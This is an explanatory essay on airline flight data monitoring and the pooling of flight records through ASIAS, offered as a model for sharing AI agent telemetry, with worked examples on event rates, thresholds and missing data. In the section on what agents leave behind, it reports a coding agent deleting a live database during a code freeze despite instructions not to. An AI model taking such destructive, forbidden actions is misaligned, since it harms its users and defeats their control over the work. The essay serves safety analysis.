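# Airline flight data sharing as a model for disclosing AI agent activity

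## What is flight data monitoring, and why consider it for AI agents?

Flight data monitoring is the routine collection and analysis of digital recordings from ordinary airline flights, so that an airline can find risks before they lead to an accident. *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), the UK Civil Aviation Authority's handbook for airlines, defines it as the "systematic, pro-active use of digital flight data from routine operations", within a safety culture that does not aim to punish. In the United States the practice is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance, or FOQA. An airline regularly collects the data from its aircraft, runs software that flags whenever a flight crossed a preset limit, and tracks how often this happens. More than 150 carriers worldwide now do this, including every major American airline, according to Werfelman (2025), in *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. Many American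 carriers also pool their data in ASIAS, a joint government and industry system.

Companies that build or use AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction, can also keep detailed automatic records. Whether they could analyse and pool those records as airlines do with flight data depends on what the airlines' arrangement involves. That arrangement is easy to confuse with two older ways of learning about safety, accident investigation and incident reporting.

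Four public bodies matter most here. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules for American civil aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but does not regulate. NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency, runs a confidential incident reporting system for the FAA. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member states write into their own laws.

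### Two recorders on one aircraft

Sensors on a modern airliner measure its speed, altitude, engine temperatures, control positions and much else. A device called the flight data acquisition unit gathers the readings and sends them to the flight data recorder, or "black box", which has to survive a crash. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1997), a study of the early American monitoring programs by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a sealed container that can withstand impact, fire and submersion in water. The recorder typically keeps the last 25 hours of flight data, which investigators read after an accident or serious incident.

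The quick access recorder receives a second data stream from the same acquisition unit. It needs no armour because it is designed for a mechanic to remove its disk or memory card during routine servicing. It also usually records more than the crash recorder. According to GAO, in 1997 the FAA required crash recorders on existing transport aircraft to capture between 16 and 29 parameters (measured quantities such as altitude or landing gear position), while modern aircraft made 200 to 500 available for monitoring. By 2004, when the FAA published *Flight Operational Quality Assurance*, its guidance to airlines on running a monitoring program, some quick access recorders supported over 2,000 parameters and sampled them far more often than the crash recorder did. Newer models send their data to the airline wirelessly once the aircraft has parked.

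How the data is used matters more than which device records it. Older crash recorders used tape that wore out with frequent reading, which was one reason for fitting a second device for monitoring. Solid-state crash recorders do not have that problem, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that some operators use them for monitoring. The same recorder can then provide data for both an accident inquiry and a monthly review of ordinary landings.

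### From British airworthiness research to the FAA's demonstration

Crash recorders came before flight data monitoring. American authorities made them mandatory in 1958, when the devices captured only six parameters. Within a few years, some European airlines had begun to look at recordings from uneventful flights. AeroSafety World (2007), the magazine of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, credits British Airways and TAP Air Portugal with pioneering the practice in the early 1960s.

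The British work began as engineering research and had little to do with pilots. According to GAO, it started in 1962 to check airworthiness criteria, the standards authorities use to judge whether an aircraft is fit to fly. *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme* (Owen, 1971) reported on the programme's achievements between 1962 and 1969. By then its scope had widened. *Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Data-Recording Programme* (Cardrick and Mephan, 1970) covered "special events" in the handling and control of aircraft from January 1963 to February 1966. British Airways later named its fleet-wide monitoring system Special Events Search and Master Analysis.

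Other airlines followed. All Nippon Airways started a program in 1974, and Japan Airlines put a printer in the cockpit so that pilots could check their own performance. In the United States, Trans World Airlines monitored a few parameters on approaches and landings from the late 1960s, but the practice did not spread there until the 1990s. The Flight Safety Foundation, which had seen its members use such programs abroad, studied the idea for the FAA. In its 1992 report, the Foundation coined the term FOQA and recommended a trial.

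According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, the agency announced an agreement in February 1995 with the main pilots' union and the airlines' trade association to use recorder data to analyse safety trends. A three-year, $5.5 million demonstration program began that July. The FAA bought quick access recorders for 15 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines: United, US Airways and Continental. By late 1997, according to GAO, four American airlines and about 33 foreign ones had a program. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), which added legal protection for the programs to the agency's rules, reported that the demonstration had yielded objective safety information about everyday flying that no other source could provide.

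ICAO then made monitoring an international standard from January 2005 for air transport in aircraft above 27 tonnes, and Britain made it a legal requirement. The FAA still does not require it.

### Three flows of safety information

Accident investigation is the oldest and most detailed source of safety information. A team may spend months studying the wreckage, recordings and witness accounts from one accident. But fatal accidents on large airlines are too rare to be a good measure of whether safety is improving. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) points out that changes in the fatal accident rate may come too late to show how a new program or piece of equipment has affected risk.

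Voluntary reports fill part of the gap. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe close calls and mistakes, including their own. The largest such scheme is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which had received more than 1.8 million reports by 2021 and was taking in about 100,000 a year, according to Hooey's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021). People can explain what they believed and why they acted, which no sensor records. But they also misremember. According to the FAA's page about the system, even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in clear air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder's figures. People also choose what to report, and some never report anything. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS reports to work out distributions or trends, though it considers them very effective for spotting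 hazards that deserve a closer look.

Routine monitoring doesn't depend on anyone choosing to come forward. It records every flight by an aircraft with the right equipment, whether or not the crew noticed anything odd. But the record doesn't show what the crew intended. According to GAO, flight data show "what" happened and reports are more likely to explain "why", and airlines try to use them together. In the British handbook's example of a hard landing, the crew's report gives the context, the flight data give the force of the impact, and the engineers' report gives the effect on the aircraft.

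### Counting the flights on which nothing went wrong

Monitoring also differs from reports in counting the occasions on which an event could have happened, and this difference matters most for the comparison with AI. Suppose an airline learns of 40 hard landings at one airport in a year. If its aircraft landed there 400 times, one landing in ten was hard, which is a serious problem. If they landed there 40,000 times, the rate was one in a thousand. The 40 is a numerator, and it means little without the denominator, which here is the total number of landings.

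The number of reports that reach a voluntary system is roughly a product of three things:

reports = flights × chance of an event per flight × chance that someone reports it

Safety analysts want to know how often events occur per flight. They can't work this out from the number of reports alone, because that also depends on how many flights there were and what share of events got reported. Airlines and governments count departures, but the share reported is unknown and can change. A publicity campaign or a change in the terms of immunity can raise the number of reports while the flying stays the same. Flight data monitoring captures nearly all events, at least of the kinds its software looks for. It also draws the events and the flights from the same set of recordings, so analysts can divide one by the other to get a rate.

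British rules protect that calculation. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* calls for "all flights measurement", in which an airline keeps snapshots from each flight to establish what normal practice looks like. Its companion text, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, states that the duty covers every individual aircraft within the rule's scope, not a subset the operator selects. Without that condition, an airline could monitor only its best-flown routes and report an excellent rate. The first American programs covered only part of each fleet, mostly the newer aircraft, so their rates applied only to those aircraft.

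Even with a complete denominator, a rate can hide a problem if it covers too broad a category. After a Boeing 767 made a hard landing at Bristol, in England, investigators went through the operator's past data and found an unusually high rate of hard landings on runway 09 compared with the other runway. The airline already had the recordings it needed to see this beforehand, but it had calculated its rates by airport, and Bristol's looked unremarkable. The UK Civil Aviation Authority now recommends that operators analyse landings by runway as well.

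An accurate rate also doesn't show that the event being measured matters. The National Research Council observed in 2009 that nobody had proved that any of the lesser events analysts track are precursors of accidents. This is a weakness in the case for monitoring, but it applies equally to incident reports, which also don't provide an accurate rate.

### What an AI agent leaves behind

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and act in "open-ended environments", for example by placing a phone call or ordering something from a website. Unlike a chatbot, which deals only with its user, an agent acts outside the conversation, usually by sending commands to tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a program that runs code. An agent can also work from a loose instruction, unlike conventional software.

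A programmer asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop. The agent opens a dozen files, edits two of them, runs the tests, reads an error message and edits again. Before changing the customer database, it asks for permission, and the programmer agrees. The software around the agent can log each tool call and its time, the permissions the agent held, the human approval, the errors and the total running time. These machine-made records are called agent telemetry. For systems of several agents working together, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adds the messages they exchange and what they read from and write to shared memory.

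Nothing went wrong in that session, so no incident database would contain it. By contrast, in July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the software), despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 487 publicly disclosed events involving agents. The registry shows that such a failure can happen, but not how many agents with the same access had worked through a code freeze without harm. If anyone has that figure, it is in their telemetry.

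Under this proposal, developers, who train the models, and deployers, who use agents built on those models, would pool records of ordinary sessions as well as sessions that went wrong.

### Which part of aviation AI researchers have borrowed

Writers on AI safety often cite aviation, but mostly for its incident reports. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) recounts that aviation's databases inspired the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections of AI incidents. Its contributors and editors fill it from news coverage, and it held 962 incidents in March 2025. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) presents the same database as a counterpart to those of the FAA and NASA. Kumar and colleagues name NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a precedent for their registry and, like ASRS, decline to estimate how common any failure is. One of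 the few exceptions to this focus on incident reports is *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), a study of self-driving car companies, which points to aviation's progress from black boxes to flight data monitoring as an example of how competitors can learn from one another continuously.

With AI, all three terms of the multiplication above are uncertain. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) make essentially this point in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, noting that a rise in reported incidents may reflect more harm per use, more use, or more press attention. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) also warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

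The registry's own figures show how easily such a collection can mislead. Among its records of generative AI systems that took an action themselves, real harm followed in 8% of cases where the agent needed human approval and in 54% of cases where it was fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues decline to treat this gap as an argument for human approval, though the argument may be right. Most of the registry consists of weaknesses that researchers demonstrated or disclosed before anyone was harmed, and the approval group contained only two events of any other kind. Nobody knows how many sessions of either type took place.

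Some researchers have tried to estimate the missing number using substitutes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and finds usage growing substantially faster. That would be reassuring if the indices were better, but they rest on three annual data points, the incident index mixes near misses with actual harm, and the usage index relies heavily on consumer products although the report is mainly about businesses and agents. Abraham and colleagues had better data for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven autonomously. For deepfakes, they had no measure of use comparable to miles driven, so they counted the "stars" that programmers had given to eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars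 less weight.

Developers and deployers have a better source, but outsiders cannot see it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they can collect activity logs and details of the tools involved for their own systems, while public databases contain neither. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) says the most direct way to get the denominators is to partner with deploying organisations for access to their internal audit data. Airlines were in much the same position when their monitoring programs began. They had the recordings and had to decide what to count and whom to tell.

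## How does the recording of one flight become a safety statistic?

Several weeks can pass between a sensor reading in flight and a percentage in an airline's monthly safety report, and an error at any step can change the percentage. The FAA set out the American process in 2004 guidance that it still lists as active. For Europe, *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021) gives practical advice from European Operators Flight Data Monitoring (EOFDM), a voluntary forum that includes airlines, regulators and software vendors.

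In an invented example, a twin-engine airliner approaches an airport among hills one evening. It is flying a little too fast, and its crew set the flaps late. The landing is smooth and nobody files a report.

### From memory card to feet and knots

During the flight, the quick access recorder stores most measurements once per second. In 2004 the FAA put the average at about 7.2 megabytes of data per aircraft per day. A mechanic removes the memory card at a scheduled maintenance stop, typically every 3 to 20 days, and sends it or its contents to the airline's monitoring office. This step isn't needed on aircraft with a wireless link.

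The office receives a long string of bits. The analysis software needs a logical frame layout, which maps where each measurement sits in the string, to convert the bits into engineering units such as knots, feet and degrees. The data is easy to misinterpret. EOFDM warns that a 0 in the parameter for whether an aircraft is on the ground can mean "on the ground" in one layout and "airborne" in another. A parameter labelled "flap position" may give the position of the flaps themselves or of the lever in the cockpit.

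The software also has to calculate some quantities that the sensors don't supply directly. To get height above the runway, for example, it finds the aircraft's altitude at touchdown and works backwards.

The next step is to check for bad data. A reading may jump to an absurd value for a moment, freeze, or stay too high. Some software also counts maintenance work on the ground as a flight. EOFDM describes a helicopter program that used groundspeed to decide when to measure how quickly the nose pitched at take-off. Some of the aircraft had no groundspeed parameter, so the program recorded a pitch rate of zero for many flights, which distorted the statistics until analysts switched to airspeed.

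### Putting numbers on an unstable approach

Once the data is clean, the software can search it for events. One of the most important is the unstable approach, in which an aircraft nears the runway too high, too fast, out of line or not yet set up for landing. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* cites figures from the airlines' international trade association showing that 61% of accidents from 2012 to 2016 happened during approach and landing. Of those, 16% involved an unstable approach, or roughly one accident in ten overall.

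Airlines broadly agree on the idea, but software needs exact limits. *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) gives twelve criteria for the last 1,000 feet above the runway. They were chosen by experts from Data4Safety, a European data-sharing programme coordinated by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Eight of the criteria have a lower and a higher threshold, and a breach counts only if the aircraft stays beyond the threshold for a few seconds. The table shows these eight, with deviations above and below the glide path in one row.

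| Measurement | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Descent rate | Over 1,200 feet per minute for 5 seconds | Over 1,500 feet per minute for 3 seconds |
| High airspeed | Over 20 knots above reference speed for 3 seconds | Over 35 knots above for 3 seconds |
| Low airspeed | Over 5 knots below reference speed for 3 seconds | Over 10 knots below for 3 seconds |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | Above 10° or below −3° for 3 seconds | Above 15° or below −10° for 3 seconds |
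| Bank to either side | Over 15° for 3 seconds | Over 30° for 3 seconds |
| Above or below the glide path | Over 1 dot for 5 seconds | Over 2 dots for 5 seconds |
| Left or right of the runway's centreline | Over 1 dot for 5 seconds | Over 1.5 dots for 5 seconds |

The reference speed is the basic landing speed for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. A dot is one division on the cockpit instrument that shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the radio guidance to the runway. The remaining four criteria are a late flap change, late lowering of the landing gear, certain alerts from the terrain warning system, and unusually low engine thrust for ten seconds.

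The severity of a breach also depends on height. Between 1,000 and 500 feet, crossing the lower threshold is level 1 and crossing the higher one is level 2A. Below 500 feet, the same breaches are level 2B and level 3. A breach of a criterion with only one threshold, such as late flaps, is level 2A above 500 feet and level 3 below. An approach is unstable if it breaches at least three different criteria at level 1 or 2A, or a single criterion at level 2B or 3. An unstable approach has the same level as its worst breach.

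The invented airliner weighs 65 tonnes. A sample chart in Data4Safety's guidance gives a reference speed of 141 knots for that weight with the flaps at 40 degrees. At 900 feet the aircraft flies at 165 knots for four seconds, 24 knots above the reference speed. It then descends at 1,300 feet per minute for six seconds, and at 700 feet the crew move the flaps to their final setting. The software finds two breaches at level 1 and one at level 2A, so it logs an unstable approach of level 2A. It would have logged nothing if the crew had set the flaps before 1,000 feet. The same rapid descent at 400 feet would have been enough on its own for the software to log an unstable approach.

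These limits are compromises, because with a lower limit on descent rate, such as 1,000 feet per minute, and a shorter duration, such as three seconds, the software flagged too many approaches that the experts considered false alarms. They refined the definition on about 1.4 million flights by eight aircraft models, all jets above 27 tonnes, and they encourage airlines to try values that better suit their fleets.

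Many airlines set their own limits. The FAA's sample list of events leaves most limits as an "x" for each airline to fill in from its manuals, and elsewhere its guidance uses 1,000 feet per minute as an example of a descent limit. An airline that adopted that figure would count more fast descents than one using the Data4Safety limits, even if their pilots flew identically. Limits can also vary within an airline. The UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that software can apply different rules at particular airports, for instance where aircraft approach more steeply than usual to reduce noise over houses.

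The choice of threshold also affects how early an airline learns of a problem. In an example from EOFDM, an aircraft's manufacturer limits landing force to 2.1 g (2.1 times the normal pull of gravity). An airline that sets its threshold below 2.1 g can see how close its landings come to the limit, while a higher threshold detects only landings that need a maintenance inspection, when the aircraft may already be damaged.

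A high severity level doesn't necessarily mean high risk, because the software assigns the level from the flight data alone, without information on the weather, the traffic or what the controllers told the crew. EOFDM therefore treats risk as a separate judgement, for people to make using all the available evidence.

### The monitoring team and the gatekeeper

An analyst checks whether the flagged approach is a valid event, because an aircraft can cross a limit when nothing has gone wrong. In the FAA's example, a crew lines up with one runway and then, as planned, sidesteps to land on the parallel one. The software detects a large deviation from the first runway's centreline. Analysts mark such cases as invalid so that they don't inflate the rate. EOFDM recommends checking every high-severity event this way. It also recommends testing each new definition on flights with known problems, to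 see how many the software misses, and then on a week or a month of ordinary flights, to see how many false alarms it raises.

Valid events go to the monitoring team, which consists of airline staff and, where pilots have a union, union representatives. The team decides what needs attention and recommends corrective action. The software hides identifying details when it first processes the data, so the team does not see the crew's names.

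The gatekeeper, usually a working captain chosen by the union, can restore the link between a flight's data and its crew for a limited time. Under the FAA's guidance, nobody may approach a pilot about an event without the gatekeeper's agreement, and the gatekeeper normally contacts the pilot. The team usually reserves contact for events it can't understand from the data. In one of the FAA's examples, an airline only tracks how often its aircraft bank beyond 45 degrees, but may contact the crew if the bank reaches 60. Agreements with the pilots' unions settle the details. The captain of the invented flight might tell the gatekeeper that controllers had kept the aircraft high to avoid other traffic, which no sensor on board would have recorded.

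The gatekeeper has only a short time to ask a crew about a flight. Under the FAA's model plan, the airline has seven business days after receiving the data to check it, and then permanently removes the identifying details. The memory card may have already spent up to 20 days on the aircraft, so the gatekeeper could be asking about an approach flown a month earlier. If a pattern emerges only after half a year, the airline can no longer ask the earlier crews about it. Removing the details protects pilots' privacy, but the protection is weaker in a small operation. EOFDM warns that when a statistic covers only a few flights, someone with the crew schedule may be able to work out who flew them.

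### From events to a monthly trend

The airline adds the invented approach to its count of valid events, then converts the count into a rate, usually per 1,000 or 10,000 flights analysed, to make the figure readable. In the FAA's model plan, the monitoring team meets monthly to review trends in these rates by aircraft type, airport or phase of flight.

The FAA's rule on monitoring programs calls the result aggregate data, which the FAA defines as "summary statistical indices that are associated with FOQA event categories", calculated from many flights. An example is the average descent rate at an airport, as opposed to the trace of one descent. An airline with an approved program has to give the FAA aggregate data and tell it about corrective action, but does not have to share the recordings.

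The FAA considers aggregate data more useful than a detailed record of one flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every aircraft type descends too fast at one airport, the arrival route is a likely cause. If only one type does, the airline might look at how it trains crews for that type.

Corrective action can mean new training, a different procedure or redesigned equipment. The UK Civil Aviation Authority expects an airline's safety manager to pass the problem to the manager responsible for the activity involved, who should act within a time that reflects the problem's severity. In the United States, the FAA can withdraw approval from a program if the airline makes too little effort to correct an adverse trend. After a correction, the monitoring team watches the same rate in later months to see whether it worked.

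That comparison fails if someone has changed the definition in the meantime. CAA Oman's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP FOQA) Manual Compliance Checklist* (2026) calls for airlines to review their thresholds periodically and to document and approve each change. Without such a record, the effect of a stricter limit can be mistaken for worse flying.

### Counting exceptions or measuring every flight

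Counting events discards most of the data, because a landing just under the limit and a perfect one both count as zero events. Airlines therefore also study the distribution of values saved from every flight, such as the highest airspeed on final approach. The FAA calls these values routine operational measurements.

Suppose an airline makes 12,000 landings in a year, with an average force of 1.3 g and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2 g. The next year, the average rises to 1.4 g. If the values follow a bell curve, the airline should expect about 0.4 landings above 2.1 g in the first year and 2.8 in the second. A rise from zero or one to three could easily be luck. But with 12,000 measurements a year, the margin of error on each average is only about 0.004 g, so the airline can be sure its landings have become harder.

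The average of a distribution can stay the same while the values spread out in both directions, so EOFDM advises analysts to plot the data before they summarise it. It also cautions against relying on the bell curve for rare extremes. If an airline that has never had a landing above 3 g estimates the chance of one by fitting a bell curve to its past landings, the estimate could be far too low. The same caution applies to the expected counts of 0.4 and 2.8.

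The two methods are useful together because events lead analysts to flights that deserve a closer look, while distributions can show a gradual change across the fleet before many flights cross a limit. If the airline keeps the measurements, it can also apply a new threshold to old flights, which keeps the trend comparable when the definition of an event changes.

Data4Safety combines the methods in its criterion for low thrust. No single limit suited every engine, so its experts examined the distribution of fan speeds on approach for each combination of aircraft and engine and set the threshold at the lowest 1%. The criterion flags thrust that is unusually low for that combination, whether or not it is dangerous.

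### An invented fleet with one troublesome airport

All the figures in this example are invented. An airline analyses 12,000 approaches and finds that 360 (3.0%) were unstable. At the airport among the hills, 48 of 400 approaches (12%) were unstable.

With only 400 approaches, chance could have pushed that figure up or down. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a sense of how far:

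0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400) = 0.12 ± 0.032

The interval runs from roughly 9% to 15%, well above the 3% for the whole fleet. At the fleet's rate, the airport would have had about 12 unstable approaches instead of 48. The size of the difference matters because an airline that checks 60 airports should expect about three to fall outside a 95% interval by luck alone. Luck is very unlikely to produce four times the expected number of unstable approaches. The formula assumes that each approach is independent of the others, which isn't true of 20 approaches in the same gale. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat larger, though hardly enough for the interval to include 3%.

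The airline can look for a cause by grouping the 48 approaches by runway, aircraft type, time of day and the criteria they breached. Perhaps 40 were on one runway, and nearly all involved a fast descent that started too high. The monitoring team might then brief crews to slow down earlier on that arrival, and check the rate again in three months.

An airline whose flights have unstable approaches at one airport 12% of the time can't tell from its own data whether the problem lies with the airport or its crews. If other airlines have the same rate there, the likely cause is something they share, such as the terrain, the published route or how controllers handle arrivals. Retraining one airline's crews would not remove it. If the others have a rate of 3%, the airline should look at its own procedures. The airline also can't tell whether a rate of 3.0% across its whole fleet is good or bad.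 It needs competitors' figures, calculated with the same definition, to answer both questions.

### Flights missing from the record

The airline in the example analysed 12,000 approaches but may have flown more. Data can be missing because memory cards fill up or get lost in transit, recorders fail, or aircraft have no suitable equipment. EOFDM advises airlines to collect data from at least 80% of flights. European rules set a minimum of 60% for an airline that wants to start an alternative training programme for its pilots, and 80% to extend one.

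If the invented airline actually flew 16,000 approaches, it lost the data from a quarter of them. If the missing approaches resemble the rest, the rate is still about 3.0%, only slightly less certain. But an airline is more likely to lose data from some places than others. Mechanics usually collect the cards at maintenance bases, and EOFDM tells analysts to check whether any airfields are under-represented because data is hard to recover there. If 6% of the 4,000 missing approaches were unstable, they would add 240 to the 360 already counted, and the true rate would be 600 in 16,000, or 3.75%.

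The confidence interval does not account for this. For 360 events in 12,000 approaches, it runs from 2.7% to 3.3%, which excludes the true rate. The formula covers only chance variation and assumes that the recorded flights are typical. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 2.25%, if none of the missing approaches were unstable, to 27%, if all of them were.

Missing data can also create a false trend. Suppose the airline divides its events by all the flights it flew because that number is easier to get. If the share of flights it records falls from 90% to 60%, its event rate will appear to fall by a third even though its pilots fly as before. EOFDM therefore recommends dividing by flights analysed. This corrects for the number of missing flights, but the rate will still be biased if those flights differ from the recorded ones. To check for this, the airline can compare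 its recordings with its flight schedule, which lists every departure, and see which airports and aircraft the missing flights came from.

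## How do rival airlines pool their data, and who may see it?

Airlines need their competitors' data to interpret their own, and some hazards are so rare that a single airline might never notice them. In August 2006, a regional jet crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, after its crew tried to take off from the wrong runway. FAA analysts then searched 5.4 million safety records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events. Jay Pardee, who directed the agency's safety analysis office, said in AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) that probably no single carrier's database would have revealed more than one of them.

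Most of those records were already in government databases, but the airlines' flight recordings were not. Airlines had reason to keep them private, because a list of an airline's fast descents could interest a competitor, a lawyer suing the airline or an FAA inspector looking for violations. ASIAS, which the FAA and the industry launched in October 2007, had to show airlines each other's statistics without releasing any airline's records.

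### An agreement with MITRE

Each member signs a memorandum of understanding with the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA. The agreement sets out how identifying details will be removed from the airline's data, how MITRE will store it, and what ASIAS may use it for. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2020) calls MITRE the "trusted third party" and describes its centre as a neutral site that could protect the data from disclosure. The airlines would not share sensitive data until these protections were in place.

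MITRE maintains the system, keeps the data confidential and calculates the pooled results. According to ASIAS's website, participants keep ownership of the data they submit, no other participant can access it directly, and MITRE has no commercial interest in it. However, the FAA pays for MITRE's work, so MITRE is not financially independent of the regulator. Its neutrality depends on the agreements it has signed with the airlines and on a joint board that controls how it uses their data.

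In 2008, the first version of ASIAS left the source data with the airlines, according to AeroSafety World. Software on the connection sent MITRE only de-identified aggregate data, encrypted and in one direction. The arrangement later became more centralised. By 2013, airlines were removing the names of crews and companies themselves and then sending the data to MITRE, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), a Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General audit that Congress had ordered after a fatal crash in 2009.

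Each member airline can log in to a web portal and see its own figures beside everyone else's, so the system must keep some record of which data came from which airline, even after the airlines' names are removed. De-identification hides the source of the data from other members and from the analysts who work on a study.

### The board that authorises each study

Until recently, the ASIAS Executive Board oversaw all use of the data. Its members came from several FAA offices, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour unions, and one of its two chairs came from the industry. The board approved every analysis and decided which safety team should receive the findings, so an FAA manager with a question about the pooled data had to persuade a board that included the airlines and the pilots' unions. The Issue Analysis Team, a group of specialists from the member organisations, proposed priorities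 and carried out the board's instructions.

In 2024, ASIAS became part of the United States Aerospace Safety Team (USAST), another joint body of government and industry. USAST is now responsible for safeguarding members' trust in the system and for deliberating over each analysis.

Today, a working group does the initial evaluation of a possible problem. A second team then decides whether to enter it in a national register of safety issues and investigate further. If the problem needs a remedy, it usually goes to a body such as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which government and industry agree on voluntary measures to prevent accidents. ASIAS itself cannot make an airline change anything.

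### Joining a flight to its radar track

The recorder on the hypothetical airliner captured its fast descent, but not the controllers' instruction that led to it. ASIAS can look for such causes in other sources, through a process the FAA calls fusion.

Software joins data from the successive radars that track an aircraft into one continuous path from departure to arrival. MITRE then adds the readings from the aircraft's recorder, any report the crew filed with their airline, any report from the controllers, and the weather. Recordings of radio conversations also help explain what happened. Michael Basehore, who managed ASIAS for the FAA, said in 2013 that without them, analysts could see an aircraft leave its assigned departure route but couldn't tell whether the controller had offered the crew a short cut.

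Matching these sources creates a privacy problem. To attach a pilot's report to the right flight, the software needs details such as the date and flight number, which could also identify the pilot. According to the FAA, ASIAS removes details such as the aircraft's tail number at intake. It encrypts other flight-specific information and removes it before combining the records, under handling rules meant to keep the combined record anonymous. A combined record is still more revealing than any of its parts, because few flights share the same path, weather and sequence of events. That may help explain why members did not agree to join their data flight by flight until 2015, eight years after ASIAS began. MITRE had a working prototype within two years, but in 2020 analysts were still merging much of the data by hand.

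Even without full fusion, the first study that the board ordered showed the value of comparing sources. Pilots were getting unexplained alerts from their terrain warning systems near several airports in mountainous country, and the FAA worried that crews would learn to ignore them. According to AeroSafety World, flight data from the airlines showed where the alerts clustered and how high the aircraft were. Analysts laid those points over a terrain map, the radar tracks of arriving aircraft and the minimum altitudes at which controllers could direct traffic. They found that some crews had received the alerts after controllers directed them into sharp turns or steep descents. Neither the airlines nor the FAA could have found this alone, because the airlines didn't have the controllers' data and the FAA didn't have the alerts.

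### What members get back

Since 2010, ASIAS has provided benchmarks that let an airline compare its own rate of an event with a pooled rate for other airlines. Paul Morell, a US Airways captain who was then the board's industry chair, gave two examples of their use in an interview in *Sharing the Wealth* (Rosenkrans, 2013). He might believe that US Airways was doing well until the pooled figures showed otherwise, or he might find a problem at one airport and ask, "am I the only one that has that problem?"

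Airlines set their own limits for events, so ASIAS develops its own metrics and applies them to all members' data. Written reports are harder to standardise because airlines sort them into different categories. MITRE translates the reports into common terms, uses software to classify them, and calculates only trends from them, not rates.

A directed study examines the causes of one problem in depth, as the terrain warning study did. ASIAS had completed only seven of these studies by January 2013, in a little over five years. It also continuously monitors known risks, such as unstable approaches. When CAST introduces a remedy, the same metrics can show whether the problem becomes less common. ASIAS also searches for unidentified hazards, sometimes using software to pick out unusual flights.

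Some of the leads come from people at InfoShare, a closed meeting where airlines describe their problems to each other. It is held twice a year and attended by more than 500 airline safety professionals, along with government staff. If several people describe the same difficulty with an arrival route, ASIAS analysts can search the pooled data to find out how common it is.

### Two hundred members, but fewer than fifty airlines

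ASIAS has grown quickly, though sources count its members differently. The Office of Inspector General counted 11 original members when MITRE took over the system in 2007, while according to ASIAS's own history, seven airlines signed agreements that year. By January 2013 it had 44 member airlines. In June 2026, the United States told an international meeting that ASIAS had over 200 operators.

Most of the later growth in membership came from outside the airlines. The FAA counted 45 commercial carriers in March 2020, only one more than in 2013, but by then 98 corporate and business operators had also joined. Flying schools and helicopter operators have joined too. The number of flights recorded in ASIAS grew from a few hundred thousand in 2007 to over 9 million in January 2013 and over 31 million in 2020.

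An airline can belong to ASIAS without sharing its flight data. In 2013, ASIAS had flight data for only about 41% of all flights by large American carriers, although its 44 member airlines flew 95% of them. Of the 44 members, 39 supplied reports from their pilots and only 24 supplied flight data. Another 12 had monitoring programs that MITRE had not yet connected, and the remaining eight supplied no flight data. Some older aircraft lacked the necessary equipment, and some recordings never reached the pool. One airline told the auditors that it captured only 60% to 75% of its data each month because it didn't have enough maintenance staff to download the rest.

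MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent American carriers, but noted that missing airlines and aircraft types limited ASIAS more than the number of flights did. ASIAS had no data for some types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year, such as the Saab 340 and the Beech 1900, both small propeller aircraft used on regional routes. A national rate of unstable approaches in 2013 therefore gave little information about those aircraft, even though ASIAS members flew 95% of flights.

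### Who can see the data

The table shows what each group can see. The FAA and NTSB entries describe the rules in 2012 and 2013, when the auditors and the trade press examined them most closely.

| Group | What it can see |
|---|---|
| The airline that supplied the data | Its own data, alongside pooled figures for similar airlines |
| Other members | Pooled figures and the results of studies, but not the airline's records |
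| MITRE | De-identified records from all suppliers |
| FAA headquarters | Confidential analyses, through about 70 accounts |
| FAA inspectors | Public data, and anything their assigned airline chooses to show them |
| NTSB | Summarised data relevant to an accident, if ASIAS approves the request |
| Outside researchers | Whatever an airline or MITRE agrees to share for a joint project |
| The public | Government safety databases, and FAA alerts that draw on ASIAS findings |

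Researchers have no general right to use the pool. *Collaboratively Innovating Safety Today for the Safe Air Transportation System of Tomorrow* (2025), an article by a NASA team in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, describes how the team studied unstable approaches in partnership with one airline and joined MITRE, the FAA and an airline to help design the next version of ASIAS. Universities can take part in ASIAS activities if they commit to its principles.

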